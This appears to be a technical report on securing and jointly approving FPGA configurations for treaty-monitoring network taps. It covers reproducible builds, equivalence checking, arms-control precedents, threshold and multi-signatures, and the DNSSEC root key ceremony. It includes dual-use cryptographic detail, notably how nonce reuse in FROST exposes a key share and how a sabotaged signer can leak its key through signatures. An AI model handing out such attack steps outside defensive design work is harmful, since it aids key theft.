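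Both builds in NSA's procedure use the same source, scripts, settings, tool version and operating system so that their outputs can be compared. But the second team has to buy its copy of the tools separately, and a different administrator installs it, because an attacker who knew how the first team got its software could otherwise tamper with both copies. Each team keeps the intermediate netlists so that, if the final files differ, the teams can find the step where the builds diverged. They compare unencrypted, uncompressed files, since encrypting identical designs with different random starting values would make them look different.

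The tools also have to give the same output every time. Placement is a search through possible arrangements that usually starts from a pseudo-random one, so changing the seed, the number that sets the starting arrangement, gives a different but equally valid bitstream. The order in which parallel processes finish and the name of the working folder can also affect the result. Vendors generally intend their tools to repeat a result when the version, seed and settings stay the same. NSA expects the files to match except for header information such as timestamps, and refers teams to the vendors for instructions, but it gives no figures on how often builds fail to match. The approvers could measure this before the treaty depends on it. If each built the first configuration 20 times, all 100 files should have the same hash.

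A timestamp in the file's header would spoil that comparison, because it changes the hash of the whole file. Leaving the header out of the hash would fix the mismatch, but then anyone could alter the header without invalidating the approval. It would be safer for every approver to write an agreed date into the header before hashing.

Matching hashes don't rule out sabotage at the vendor. If an insider has put a malicious function into the official release of the tools, all five approvers will build the same bad file. NSA lists this as a separate threat. The vendor's own signatures don't protect against it, and NSA considers a full inspection of the tools too costly for any single programme. If the vendor is based in P, this may be Q's main worry about the build.

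Open-source tools would reduce that dependence, since the approvers could read the tools' code and compile it themselves. Yosys performs synthesis, nextpnr handles placement and routing, and F4PGA packages open tools into a complete flow. These tools work best for chips whose bitstream formats have been reverse-engineered, such as Lattice's small iCE40 and mid-sized ECP5 families. Support for AMD's chips centres on the older 7-series. A tap on a 400 Gb/s link needs a newer, larger chip, so the approvers would probably still depend on the manufacturer's tools. They could use Yosys to synthesize a second netlist from the same source and compare its behaviour with that of the netlist from the manufacturer's tools, but that would leave the later steps, including placement and routing, unchecked.

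### Comparing the finished circuit with its source

Equivalence checking can catch a malicious function even if the vendor's own tools inserted it. The checking software first matches each storage element in one version of the design with its counterpart in the other. The output of the logic between storage elements depends only on its current inputs. For each piece of that logic, the software looks for any input that would make the two versions give different outputs. If one version had an OR gate where the other had an exclusive-OR gate, the software would find that they differ when both inputs are 1. If it can prove that no such input exists for any piece, the two versions behave identically in every case. A 64-bit trigger that random testing would take centuries to activate is no harder to find this way than any other difference.

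The software must also confirm that the bitstream contains no extra logic and that the tools have kept the chip's settings, such as its response to tampering, how it stores keys and whether its test port is closed. Even if the design's logic is correct, the bitstream can leave the test port open, and an engineer with a cable could then reach the circuit.

This kind of proof is difficult for FPGAs because synthesis tools merge, move and duplicate storage elements to make circuits faster, which makes the elements hard to match. NSA recommends checking after each step, so that the software has fewer changes to account for at once, and supplying "hints files" that list which parts correspond. The last step is the hardest to check because manufacturers keep their bitstream formats secret, and the software has to interpret the file before it can compare it with anything.

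Vendors now claim that commercial tools can check the entire path from source to bitstream. *Securing Custom Computing Devices* (Graf, 2025) pairs Questa Equivalent FPGA, which compares the source with the physical netlist, with PV-Bit, which compares the physical netlist with the bitstream. Graf's own company sells PV-Bit, so the approvers would want to test the tools on bitstreams in which they had planted faults themselves.

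An earlier method recovered the design from the bitstream by reverse engineering. According to Graf, it met problems on an aircraft project, where several tiers of subcontractors had agreements protecting their designs. His newer method is meant to respect those agreements and keep the manufacturers' formats confidential. That suits industry, but under a treaty Q would have to trust a company that knows something about the chip that Q doesn't. The parties could avoid this by choosing a chip whose manufacturer will disclose the format to all five approvers. Each could then write its own checker, although a manufacturer might refuse to reveal that much about its products to a rival state.

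NSA lets a team check the tools with either an equivalence check or a reproducible build that uses tools from two distributors. Against sabotage inside the vendor, it prescribes only the equivalence check. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the companion guide for the lowest of three assurance levels, also lists both techniques, so they are not reserved for the most sensitive systems. Rival states would want both for every full change. The reproducible build takes little effort and shows that everyone has the same file, while the equivalence check is slower and ties that file to the source they reviewed.

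Urgent repairs would need the same checks. A one-line correction can shift the placement of circuits across the chip, so the new bitstream may differ from the old one in thousands of places, and comparing the two files reveals little. Reviewers can save time by comparing the old and new source code, where the correction is easy to see, but they still have to check the whole new bitstream.

### Two reviews of the same update

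Nuclear arms control has dealt with a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to measure a host country's warhead component, but the host can't let the inspector see the measurements. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes the two reviews that the measuring equipment needs. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the equipment will not release sensitive information. In authentication, the inspector gains confidence that the equipment's output reflects the true state of the item.

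A treaty would have to define "authentication", because sources use the word differently. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, "equipment authentication" covers both concerns, while FPGA manuals use "authentication" for a chip's check of the signature on its bitstream.

P and Q are each both host and inspector, so each certifies and authenticates every update. To certify the port-number repair, P's reviewers would check whether the new random numbers could carry P's secrets, and whether the delay before each hash now depends on the packets' contents. Tolk gives a nuclear example of a timing leak, in which a short measuring time reveals a stronger radioactive source. To authenticate the same repair, P's reviewers would check whether the taps in Q still hash every packet, and whether Q could predict the supposedly random port numbers.

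The two reviews mostly favour the same designs. MacArthur and colleagues list simplicity, minimal functions, open design and complete documentation as useful for both reviews, and neither side can accept a component that only the other understands. But each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, because the host fears that the inspectors will add a transmitter and the inspectors fear that the host will add a switch.

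MacArthur and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose random selection as a way out:

1. Both sides design the equipment together and share the work of building and testing it as far as they can.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home and examine. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. Both sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

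Suppose one of five copies is chosen at random for use and another for the inspectors to take home. A host that had altered two of them would have a 30% chance of getting an altered copy into use while the inspectors took home a clean one, and a 40% chance of the inspectors taking home an altered copy as evidence. These odds hold only if the inspectors recognize an altered copy and nobody can swap copies after the draw. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood", and they leave aside cases in which a party isn't committed to the agreement, which are the most important cases between rivals.

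A bitstream is easier to share than a machine. P and Q can each take home a complete copy, examine it for as long as they like, and then use its hash to confirm that nobody has changed it, so neither needs to be the last to inspect it in private. Both still need some assurance about the boards it will run on.

For those, random selection has to happen before installation. A working tap has handled P's traffic in readable form, and Tolk rules out random selection once a device has measured something sensitive. P could supply 660 boards for its 600 sites and let Q choose 60 at random to dismantle. If P had altered 30 of the boards, Q would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If P had altered only one, Q would miss it ten times out of eleven.

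### The UK-Norway information barrier

The closest working precedent for joint design is the information barrier that Britain and Norway began developing together in 2007. An information barrier measures a secret object and displays only an agreed, harmless result. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a radiation detector attached to a box of electronics with a green and a red light. Green meant that a sealed container held the declared type of radioactive material, and red meant that it held too little or none. The box then deleted its measurements.

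The device outputs so little that inspectors can't judge from the result whether it is working properly, so Norway and the United Kingdom considered joint design essential. Each country built a prototype from the same plans, using standard commercial parts that inspectors could examine for unauthorized changes. In June 2009 they tried both in a mock dismantlement in Norway, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. The inspectors used the device four times, and each time it confirmed the material.

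Under the initiative's method, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module before use, and could then take the removed module away for checking, whereas the Los Alamos method drew complete units at random. After use, they could examine every module except the data-processing one, which had handled the secrets. That module also ran the software that decided between red and green, so inspectors had to settle any doubts about it in advance, as they would with a tap's FPGA.

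The exercise didn't test whether any of this would satisfy a suspicious inspector. The two countries report that they carried out authentication and certification only notionally and did not authenticate the equipment the host supplied. They were also allies with a shared interest in making the project work.

Later work came closer to a real inspection and met more difficulties. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests on real plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012. The barrier now checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold. The team changed its analysis to improve accuracy and tested again on standard samples in 2014. The team could estimate the rates of false alarms and missed detections in a laboratory, but interpreting a result from an unknown object in the field remained difficult.

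The team also wrote the software twice, in Ada, a high-level language, and in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but depends on a compiler to produce the machine's instructions, while assembly code is tedious to read but corresponds closely to those instructions. The 2015 paper leaves the comparison open. FPGA approvers face the same choice, since HDL is readable but passes through complex tools, while a netlist is close to the final circuit but almost unreadable.

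Norway and the United Kingdom describe the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to deploy. Authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guarding it proved "elaborate and time-consuming". They recommend a joint specification of what data the device collects, how it analyses them, and every aspect of the hardware and software. Each full change to a treaty device would require repeating much of this work, which is another reason to put rules that change often in the evaluation software.

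A more recent design makes the barrier reprogrammable. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* divides the device into a "red" side, which processes the secret measurements, and a "black" side, which receives only the harmless result and communicates with the user. The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the firmware is supplied separately. In a similar arrangement for the taps, P would supply blank FPGA boards and the approvers would supply the bitstream. P would worry less about hidden transmitters, but Q would depend more on dismantling a sample of the boards.

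### A sample update manifest

After the reviews, the approvers need to record exactly what they have agreed to in an update manifest, a short statement that identifies a bitstream by its hash and sets the conditions for its use. The hypothetical manifest below covers the port-number repair, which becomes version 7 of the tap's configuration.

| Field | Value for the repair | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
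| Device type | Network tap, board revision B, with the exact chip model | Loading the file on hardware for which nobody reviewed it |
| Target devices | Serial numbers of all 1,200 taps | Installing a laboratory test version in a data centre, or updating only one side's taps |
| Region | Whole device | Loading a file meant for one part of the chip into another |
| Type of change | Full | Passing off new logic as an extension that needs only three signatures |
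| Version | 7, with nothing lower accepted afterwards | Rollback, meaning a return to version 6 and its bug |
| Bitstream length and hash | Exact size, and a 256-bit digest | Substituting another file, or adding data to the end of this one |
| Permanent chip settings | Test port disabled, signature check on | Running the approved file on a chip that somebody can alter through its test port |
| Parameters | 200 packets per hash, never below 100 | Starting the device with settings that reveal P's data |
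| Source and build instructions | Hashes of the HDL code, scripts and tools | Reviewing one source and building from another |
| Review reports | Hashes of the certification and authentication reports from P and Q | Reusing an old review for a new file, or rewriting a report after a dispute |
| Validity | 1 March to 30 May 2031 | Activating the update early on one side, or using it indefinitely |
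| End of version 6 | 8 March 2031 | Keeping the old version in use through an earlier extension |

The device can check some of these fields itself by hashing the bitstream, comparing version numbers and looking for its own serial number in the list. It should also verify the stated type of change. If a manifest is labelled an extension but names a different bitstream from the one running, the device should reject it, however many approvers have signed.

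Other fields are useful only to people, because a tap cannot check whether the HDL code with a given hash produced the bitstream or whether anyone read the review reports. An approver can use these fields years later to rebuild the bitstream and find out who vouched for what.

The approvers should sign the entire manifest rather than the bitstream alone. If they signed only the bitstream, P could attach a later expiry date or a shorter list of taps to the approved file, and the signatures would still be valid.

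## Sharing custody of the signing key among states

The approvers can sign the manifest with a multi-signature or a threshold signature. In a multi-signature, each approver signs with its own private key, and the device checks and counts the signatures. In a threshold signature, the approvers hold shares of one private key, and when enough of them take part, they produce a single signature that looks like an ordinary one. Either method can enforce the quorums in the example, but they leave different evidence and create different problems when a member leaves or loses its key or share.

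### Counting separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the multi-signature method. The device starts with the new firmware, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorized signers and their public keys, and the required number k. It then follows these steps:

1. Compute the firmware's SHA-256 hash and start an empty list of valid signers.
2. Take the next signature. Skip it if the signer is missing from the table or is already on the list of valid signers.
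3. Check the signature against the hash with that signer's public key. If it passes, add the signer to the list.
4. Accept the update as soon as the list has k names. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

Without the check for repeated names, P could have its own signature counted four times. The device records a name only after verifying the signature, so nobody can block Q's real signature by first sending a fake one in Q's name.

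A treaty device would need a stricter version. The hash must cover the whole manifest, not just the firmware. For a full change, the device must check specifically for valid signatures from P, Q and two of the others. If it stopped at the fourth valid signature, it could read those of P, R, S and T first and never reach Q's. The device must also set k, the number of signatures required, because a cheat could otherwise supply a low value with the file.

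### Named votes or a single signature

| | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of who approved | Each signature identifies its signer | One signature, with no names |
| What the device stores | Five public keys and the quorum rules | One public key for each type of change |
| When a member changes | All 1,200 taps need a new list of keys | The holders make new shares, and the taps need nothing |
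| What a former member keeps | A key that updated taps reject | An old share that may still work alongside other old shares |

Knowing who signed matters most when an approver cheats. Suppose Q finds that some taps in P are running an unannounced extension of version 6. With separate signatures, Q can read the three names on the extension and compare them with the names on version 7. A threshold signature would show only that three of the five had signed, which leaves ten possible groups. The participants could record who took part, but Q would then have to rely on the states it suspects for those records.

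Secrecy has some value too, since R might vote more freely if P could not see how it voted. But a full change needs both P and Q, so everyone knows they signed. In the usual threshold protocols, participants also learn who else took part, so R could hide its vote only from states that didn't take part.

Blockchains use threshold signatures partly to save space, but space hardly matters here. Four signatures in ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard, take about 13 kilobytes at its middle security level, while the lookup tables of a mid-range FPGA take about 4 megabytes. A threshold signature is also simpler to check, which would matter more if the chip's built-in loader could handle only one signature.

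For rival states, separate signatures look like the better choice, because the parties will want to know who broke the rules. Threshold signatures are still useful inside a state. P could divide its key among its foreign ministry, defence ministry and AI regulator, so that signing requires any two of the three. The device would receive one ordinary signature from P, and a thief would have to break into two institutions to forge it.

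### Splitting a secret into shares

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes how to hide a number in a line or curve. It takes two points to determine a straight line, because many lines pass through any single point. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Real keys use primes of more than 70 digits, but 97 is large enough to show the method.

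If the secret is 42 and the randomly chosen slope is 17, the line is f(x) = 42 + 17x, and the secret is its value at x = 0. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 59, holder 2 receives f(2) = 76 and holder 3 receives f(3) = 93. If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, they find a difference of 34 over two steps, so the slope is 17 and the secret is 59 − 17 = 42.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. A share of 59 fits a secret of 42 with a slope of 17, but it also fits a secret of 10 with a slope of 49, and every other possible secret from 0 to 96 has a matching slope. To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

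A single line treats all holders alike, so it cannot express the full-change rule. The parties can instead write the key as a sum of three numbers, or addends. P holds one, Q holds another, and R, S and T share the last one so that any two of them can recover it. With a key of 42:

- P holds 30 and Q holds 61.
- The remaining addend is 48, because 30 + 61 + 48 = 139, which leaves 42 after subtracting 97.
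- R, S and T share the 48 along the line 48 + 20x, which gives R 68, S 88 and T 11 (108 − 97).

R and S can recover 48, since their shares differ by 20 and 68 − 20 = 48. If P, R, S and T conspired against Q, they would know 30 and 48 but would learn nothing about the key, because Q's addend could be any number.

Alternatively, the parties could use the equivalent weighted vote, splitting the key into seven shares, any six of which recover it. P and Q would each hold two shares, and the other three parties would hold one each. Ordinary threshold software can handle this if P and Q each act as two participants. Extensions and parameter changes would need a second key, shared so that any three of the five parties could use it, and the device would have to accept that key only for those purposes.

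### Making and using a key that nobody sees

Splitting a signing key among states still leaves two ways for one party to get the whole key. Whoever created the key before it was split knows it and could sign alone. If the states pool their shares to sign, whoever collects the shares also learns the key.

Distributed key generation removes the first weakness by having every holder contribute to a secret that none of them chooses. Suppose holder 1 picks the line 10 + 5x, holder 2 picks 20 + 30x and holder 3 picks 12 + 79x. Each holder privately sends every other holder the value of its line when x is the recipient's number. Holder 1 then has 15 from its own line, 50 from holder 2 and 91 from holder 3. These add up to 156, or 59 modulo 97.

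That is the same share as before, because the three lines add up to 42 + 17x, but this time nobody has seen the 42. Holder 1 knows its own contribution of 10 and one point on each of the other two lines.

A dishonest holder could send values that don't lie on one line. To expose this, each holder publishes a disguised version of its line's starting value and slope. The others can use it to check the values they received, but can't work out the original two numbers from it. The disguised starting values also combine into the public key. Every holder should commit to its contribution before seeing the others', or the last one to publish could influence the key. The tap uses the same precaution for its two random number generators.

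In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes Without the Assistance of a Mutually Trusted Party* (1990), Ingemar Ingemarsson and Gustavus Simmons described a way to set up shared secrets without a trusted dealer. Rival states would need something similar, because neither would let the other be the dealer.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how holders of key shares can produce a Schnorr signature without bringing their shares together. An ordinary Schnorr signer picks a random number for one-time use, called a nonce, and publishes a value computed from it that does not reveal it. The signer then hashes that value with the public key and the message to get a number called the challenge. The response is the nonce plus the challenge times the private key, and anyone with the public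 key can check it.

FROST divides this work into two rounds:

1. Each participant picks two nonces and publishes disguised versions of both.
2. Each participant sees the message and everyone's disguised nonces. It blends its own two nonces into one, using a factor that depends on the message and on the whole list, and computes its part of the response from its share. A coordinator adds the parts together.

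When holders 1 and 3 sign, they multiply their shares by public weights, 50 and 48, so that the results add up to the key. Modulo 97, holder 1's share of 59 becomes 50 × 59 = 40 and holder 3's share of 93 becomes 48 × 93 = 2, which add up to the key, 42. Suppose their blended nonces are 12 and 20 and the challenge is 5. Holder 1 responds with 12 + 5 × 40, which is 18 modulo 97, and holder 3 responds with 20 + 5 × 2 = 30. The coordinator adds these to get 48. A single signer with the whole key and a nonce of 12 + 20 = 32 would have computed 32 + 5 × 42 = 242, which is also 48 modulo 97. The coordinator therefore has a valid signature without having seen the shares or the key.

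The blending protects against an attack on older threshold schemes, in which a dishonest participant opens many signing sessions at once and combines the responses into a forged signature. IETF's *FROST* (2022), an early draft of the specification, covers key generation only in an appendix, which uses a trusted dealer, so the treaty's parties would have to agree on a key generation protocol separately.

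Each participant also needs fresh random nonces every time it signs. Some single-signer schemes compute the nonce from the key and the message, which protects them against a faulty random number generator. In FROST, this would let a dishonest partner recover a holder's share. Suppose holder 1 always used the nonce 12 for the same manifest. The partner could change its own nonces and ask again, so that the challenge became 7 instead of 5. Holder 1 would then respond with 1 instead of 18. The responses differ by 80 modulo 97, and dividing by 2, the difference between the challenges, gives holder 1's weighted share, 40. The partner knows the weight, so it could work out the share itself, 59.

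### Messages hidden in signatures

A signer who chooses the random number used in a digital signature can use it to hide a message. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered this while working on arms control. In *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), he recalls that in 1978 the Carter administration was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Digital signatures would have proved that the reports were genuine. Simmons showed that the signatures could also carry hidden bits, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. He called this way of hiding information a subliminal channel.

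The taps could have the same problem. P can recompute every hash that Q's processor sends out of P's data centre. But if the processor also signed its reports with Schnorr signatures, P could check that each signature was valid but not how the processor had chosen the nonce. Each signature could carry up to about 256 bits to someone who knew the processor's key. Even one signature an hour could leak up to about 768 bytes a day.

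An approver's own signing equipment could also leak the private key. A sabotaged module could try nonces until the last eight bits of the signature matched the next eight bits of the key. That would take about 256 attempts, which a fast module could make in well under a second. After 32 signatures, anyone who knew the method could assemble the full 256-bit key from them. An approver who signed an extension every month would reveal its key in less than three years.

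Some schemes, such as RSA with fixed padding, allow exactly one valid signature for each message under a given key, so P could check the signature and know that it contained nothing else. Requiring the signer to compute its nonce from the key isn't enough, because P can't check that the signer did so. FROST gives each participant less control over the signature, since it depends on everyone's nonces, but a participant who publishes last can still try many nonces and pick one that gives the bits it wants.

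Simmons also worked for years on data from seismic stations that would monitor a nuclear test ban. The host country wanted to read everything the stations sent, the monitoring country wanted to be sure nobody had altered the data, and third countries wanted proof that neither side had forged it. In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), he proposed that each party add its own authentication to the same data. Each would need to trust only the part it had supplied, and forging the data would require all of them to collude. Separate signatures on an FPGA update follow the same principle.

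In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), Simmons considered actions that need the agreement of more than one group, such as the two sides of a treaty. In these cases, as under the full-change rule, extra people from one side cannot make up for missing people from the other.

### Signatures that survive quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in Schnorr and RSA signatures, so neither FROST nor RSA would protect the taps. Petrie and Aarne would prefer quantum-resistant signatures, partly because advances in AI could bring such computers sooner. If the algorithm were easy to replace, the parties could switch to quantum-resistant signatures later, but a forger with a quantum computer might install an update on the taps before they did.

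Hash-based signatures are the most conservative option because they rely only on a good hash function. In the simplest kind, the signer prepares two secret numbers for each bit of the message's digest and publishes their hashes. To sign, the signer reveals one of the two numbers for each bit, depending on the bit's value. Each key can safely sign only one message. The 256-bit digests of two messages differ in about 128 positions, so signing both reveals both numbers at those positions, and a forger can use either one.

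Practical versions such as LMS and XMSS combine many one-time keys into a tree with a single public key. A ten-level tree allows 1,024 signatures, which is more than enough for one approver, who might sign 120 monthly extensions and a few dozen updates in ten years. But the signer has to record which one-time keys it has used, so these schemes are called stateful. If Q restored its signing module from an old backup, the module might use a key twice.

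Sharing such a key makes the problem worse. Suppose P, Q and R use one-time key number 37 to sign an extension while R, S and T, who have lost contact with the others, use it to sign a different extension. Anyone who collects both signatures can start forging. Hash functions also lack the arithmetic that FROST uses to add partial responses into a whole one. With separate signatures, each state keeps one counter for its own key without coordinating with the others.

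Stateless hash-based signatures don't need the counter but are larger. SLH-DSA, the version standardized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has signatures of about 8 to 50 kilobytes. Even four of the largest would be small compared with a bitstream.

NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard is ML-DSA, published in 2024. Its responses resemble Schnorr's, but the numbers in them must be small. A response that is too large could reveal something about the key, so the signer discards it and tries again. At the middle security level, a signature takes about five attempts on average. A group of signers must also discard large responses, but without showing them to each other, and the weights that FROST applies to the shares would turn small numbers into large ones.

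Cryptographers have found ways around this for small groups. *Threshold Signatures Reloaded* (Borin, Celi and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme that lets up to six participants jointly produce signatures that an ordinary ML-DSA verifier accepts. The participants exchange between 10.5 and 525 kilobytes, depending on how many have to sign. The scheme would work for an extension key shared among five approvers, but not for the full-change rule, which has seven weighted shares.

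The second draft of NIST's *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, from March 2025, invites teams to submit schemes for public analysis, including threshold versions of NIST's own standards. Any recommendation would come after that analysis, so a treaty drafted in 2026 could not count on a NIST standard for threshold ML-DSA. The treaty could instead use five separate ML-DSA signatures immediately, since each is an ordinary signature under the existing standard.

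The quantum-resistant schemes ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS conflict with Simmons's advice because they all let the signer choose a value that outsiders can't check. The approvers could limit the risk by building their own signing modules. For a tap's reports, P and Q could generate the random values jointly, or P could insist that the tap sign as rarely as possible.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

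The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. Trust in these signatures starts from one key pair, the root key signing key (KSK). Its private half signs shorter-lived keys, which Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the top level of the system. Resolvers around the world store the public half.

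Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, looks after the private key as part of the functions known as IANA. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides control of the key among several roles.

| Role | What the person does or controls |
|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the ceremony and holds the second key needed to open each officer's deposit box |
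| Safe controllers | Know the combination of either the equipment safe or the credentials safe, never both |
| Crypto officers, seven at each site | Each hold the key to a deposit box with a smart card inside |
| Recovery key share holders, seven in all | Each keep one share of the key that encrypts the backups |
| Internal and external witnesses | Watch and attest that everyone followed the script |

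IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers' cards to activate a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the KSK and signs with it. Restoring the backup key requires five of the seven shares. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on who holds the cards and how they store them.

This quorum is weaker than the one in FROST because the module contains the whole key and three cards only unlock it. Secret sharing protects only the backups, so an attacker who extracted the key from the module could sign without any officers.

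A typical ceremony lasts three to four hours. Staff take the module and the cards out of their safes, and three officers insert their cards one at a time. Either a Verisign representative reads out the hash of the signing request, or the software traces the request back to the previous one. The module then signs, and staff export the result and switch the module off. IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case someone's flight is late.

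Anyone can check much of this afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script, an annotated copy, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system and its hash, and the signing logs. The treaty's approvers could share similar records with each other, but would withhold them from the public if the manifest revealed sensitive details.

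Ceremonies normally take place every three months and produce signatures for the following quarter. Meeting that often became risky during the pandemic. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the April 2020 ceremony covered three quarters, as did the next one, in February 2021. The operator stored the extra signatures until Verisign needed them. Approvers who feared a diplomatic breakdown could stockpile treaty extensions in the same way, but whoever stored them could then keep the old version in use without asking anyone.

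### Replacing the root key in October 2026

The operator generated a new KSK in April 2024 and copied it to its second site that July. An earlier replacement, made in 2023, never entered service because the modules that held it were no longer supported (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). The new key appeared in the root zone in January 2025, signed with the old key. Resolvers that update automatically had to detect it there for at least 30 days before trusting it, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains.

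The switch took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the rollover went as planned. ICANN had received reports that the rollover affected some systems and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The only previous rollover was in October 2018, although the key nominally lasts five years.

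The August ceremony had prepared signatures for switching to the new key and for switching back, so the operator could reverse the change without another meeting. A treaty update could use a similar safeguard, but a cheating prover would want to keep a signed permission to return to version 6. The approvers would have to make that permission expire within days of the update.

The new KSK uses the same algorithm as the old one, 2,048-bit RSA, which is not quantum-resistant. Changing the algorithm is a separate project. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes 12 responses to a consultation that closed in April, some supportive and some raising technical concerns. Treaty parties could avoid part of the delay in changing algorithms by installing taps that can already check two kinds of signature.

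### Why rivals would need more than this

IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the KSK without an exception. But the key's operator also writes the scripts, appoints the administrator, selects the officers and runs both sites, which are in the United States.

IANA's emergency powers show that its staff ultimately control the root key. If too few officers can attend and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes and sign without the officers, while filming the event. If neither site is accessible, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it for others to trust. These rules are sensible for the DNS, because expired signatures could make names unreachable for users of every resolver that checks them. Q would be unlikely to accept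 the same rules for a treaty key if P's officials could open the boxes and sign without Q.

The officers and share holders come from many countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists current share holders from China and the United States, and a Russian officer served from 2010 to 2023. But officers and share holders serve as individuals and have no contractual duty to the operator. None can veto a signature on behalf of a government, because three other officers are enough. The ceremonies show that people can follow a detailed procedure reliably for many years when nearly everyone wants it to work, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a participant tries to sabotage it.

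Rival states could borrow the procedures without the central operator. Each would buy or build its own signing module independently, keep it at home, and have its own officials run the ceremony. Before signing, the five teams could read the manifest's hash to each other on a call, much as Verisign's representative does. Because each state would sign separately, the keys would never need to be in the same building. Q could not see whether P had stored its key carefully, but P's carelessness would expose only one of the four signatures that a full change needs.

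### Lost shares, stolen shares and new members

Share holders lose cards, change jobs and die. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had held one of the seven recovery shares since 2010, died in 2021, and his successor took over in 2022. Any five shares can restore the backup key, so the other six holders still had one more than they needed. If three or more shares are lost, the rest can't restore the key, but the operator can issue new shares while its modules still work. IANA makes every holder prove once a year that they still have their share, and it has written procedures for losing two to four shares and for losing more than four.

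The full-change rule still works if one of R, S and T loses its share, but not if P or Q does. Without P's addend, nobody can ever use the key again. Under the multi-signature method, full changes would likewise become impossible if P lost its private key. Every approver should therefore have a spare. The taps could store two public keys for each approver, one for normal use and one whose private half stays in a vault. They would have to count approvers rather than keys, because otherwise P could vote twice by signing with both.

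A copied share is harder to notice than a lost one. A spy who copied holder 1's share this year and holder 3's next year could reconstruct the whole secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung, 1995) describes how holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares regularly. They jointly create a random line that passes through 0 at x = 0, and each holder adds its value on that line to its old share. For example, adding the line 30x modulo 97 changes the shares 59, 76 and 93 to 89, 39 and 86.

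The secret is still 42, and the public key stays the same. But if the spy combined holder 1's old share of 59 with holder 3's new share of 86, the calculation would give 94 instead of 42. The refresh works only if the holders delete their old shares, and nobody can prove that they did.

This becomes a serious weakness when a member leaves. Suppose S leaves the treaty and U takes its place. R and T can create new shares for R, T and U without updating any tap. But S still has its old share, and if T secretly kept its own, the two could recover the addend that R, S and T shared. P and Q can limit the damage by changing their addends at the same time. If P moves from 30 to 35 and Q from 61 to 71, the shared addend must fall from 48 to 33 for the key to remain 42. The old 48 is then useless unless P and Q also kept their old numbers.

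With separate signatures, replacing S takes more work but requires less trust. The approvers sign a full change that removes S's public key from the taps and adds U's. Once a tap has installed the change, it rejects S's signatures, even if S has kept its private key. The taps could also wait 30 days before accepting U's signatures, as DNS resolvers do with a new root key. This would give the real approvers a month to notice if thieves had used stolen keys to add a member of their own.

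## Making the device accept only jointly signed configurations

The approvers' signatures offer protection only if every tap rejects files that lack them. Large FPGAs already have secure boot, in which each stage of start-up checks a signature on the next stage before running it. Manufacturers designed secure boot for companies that own their chips outright, so the chip checks for one owner's approval. P and Q need the chip to enforce a rule that involves at least four approvers.

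*ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) contrasts secure boot with authenticated boot, which lets any program run but stores its hash for later inspection. A tap needs secure boot, because a record of a hostile design would not stop that design from leaking P's data.

### From power-on to a running design

Secure boot depends on a boot program in read-only memory and on a set of fuses, tiny links that a strong current alters permanently. When the owner sets up the chip, it burns the hash of its public key into the fuses. On FPGAs from Altera, formerly a division of Intel, a built-in controller called the Secure Device Manager then runs every start. Intel (2019) describes most of the sequence in its security guide for the Stratix 10 family, and Intel (2023) adds the version check in its guide for the newer Agilex 7:

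1. The controller reads the fuses to find out which protections apply, and fetches the bitstream from a memory chip on the board.
2. The permanent boot program checks the manufacturer's signature on the controller's firmware, a small program that comes with the bitstream and carries out the remaining steps.
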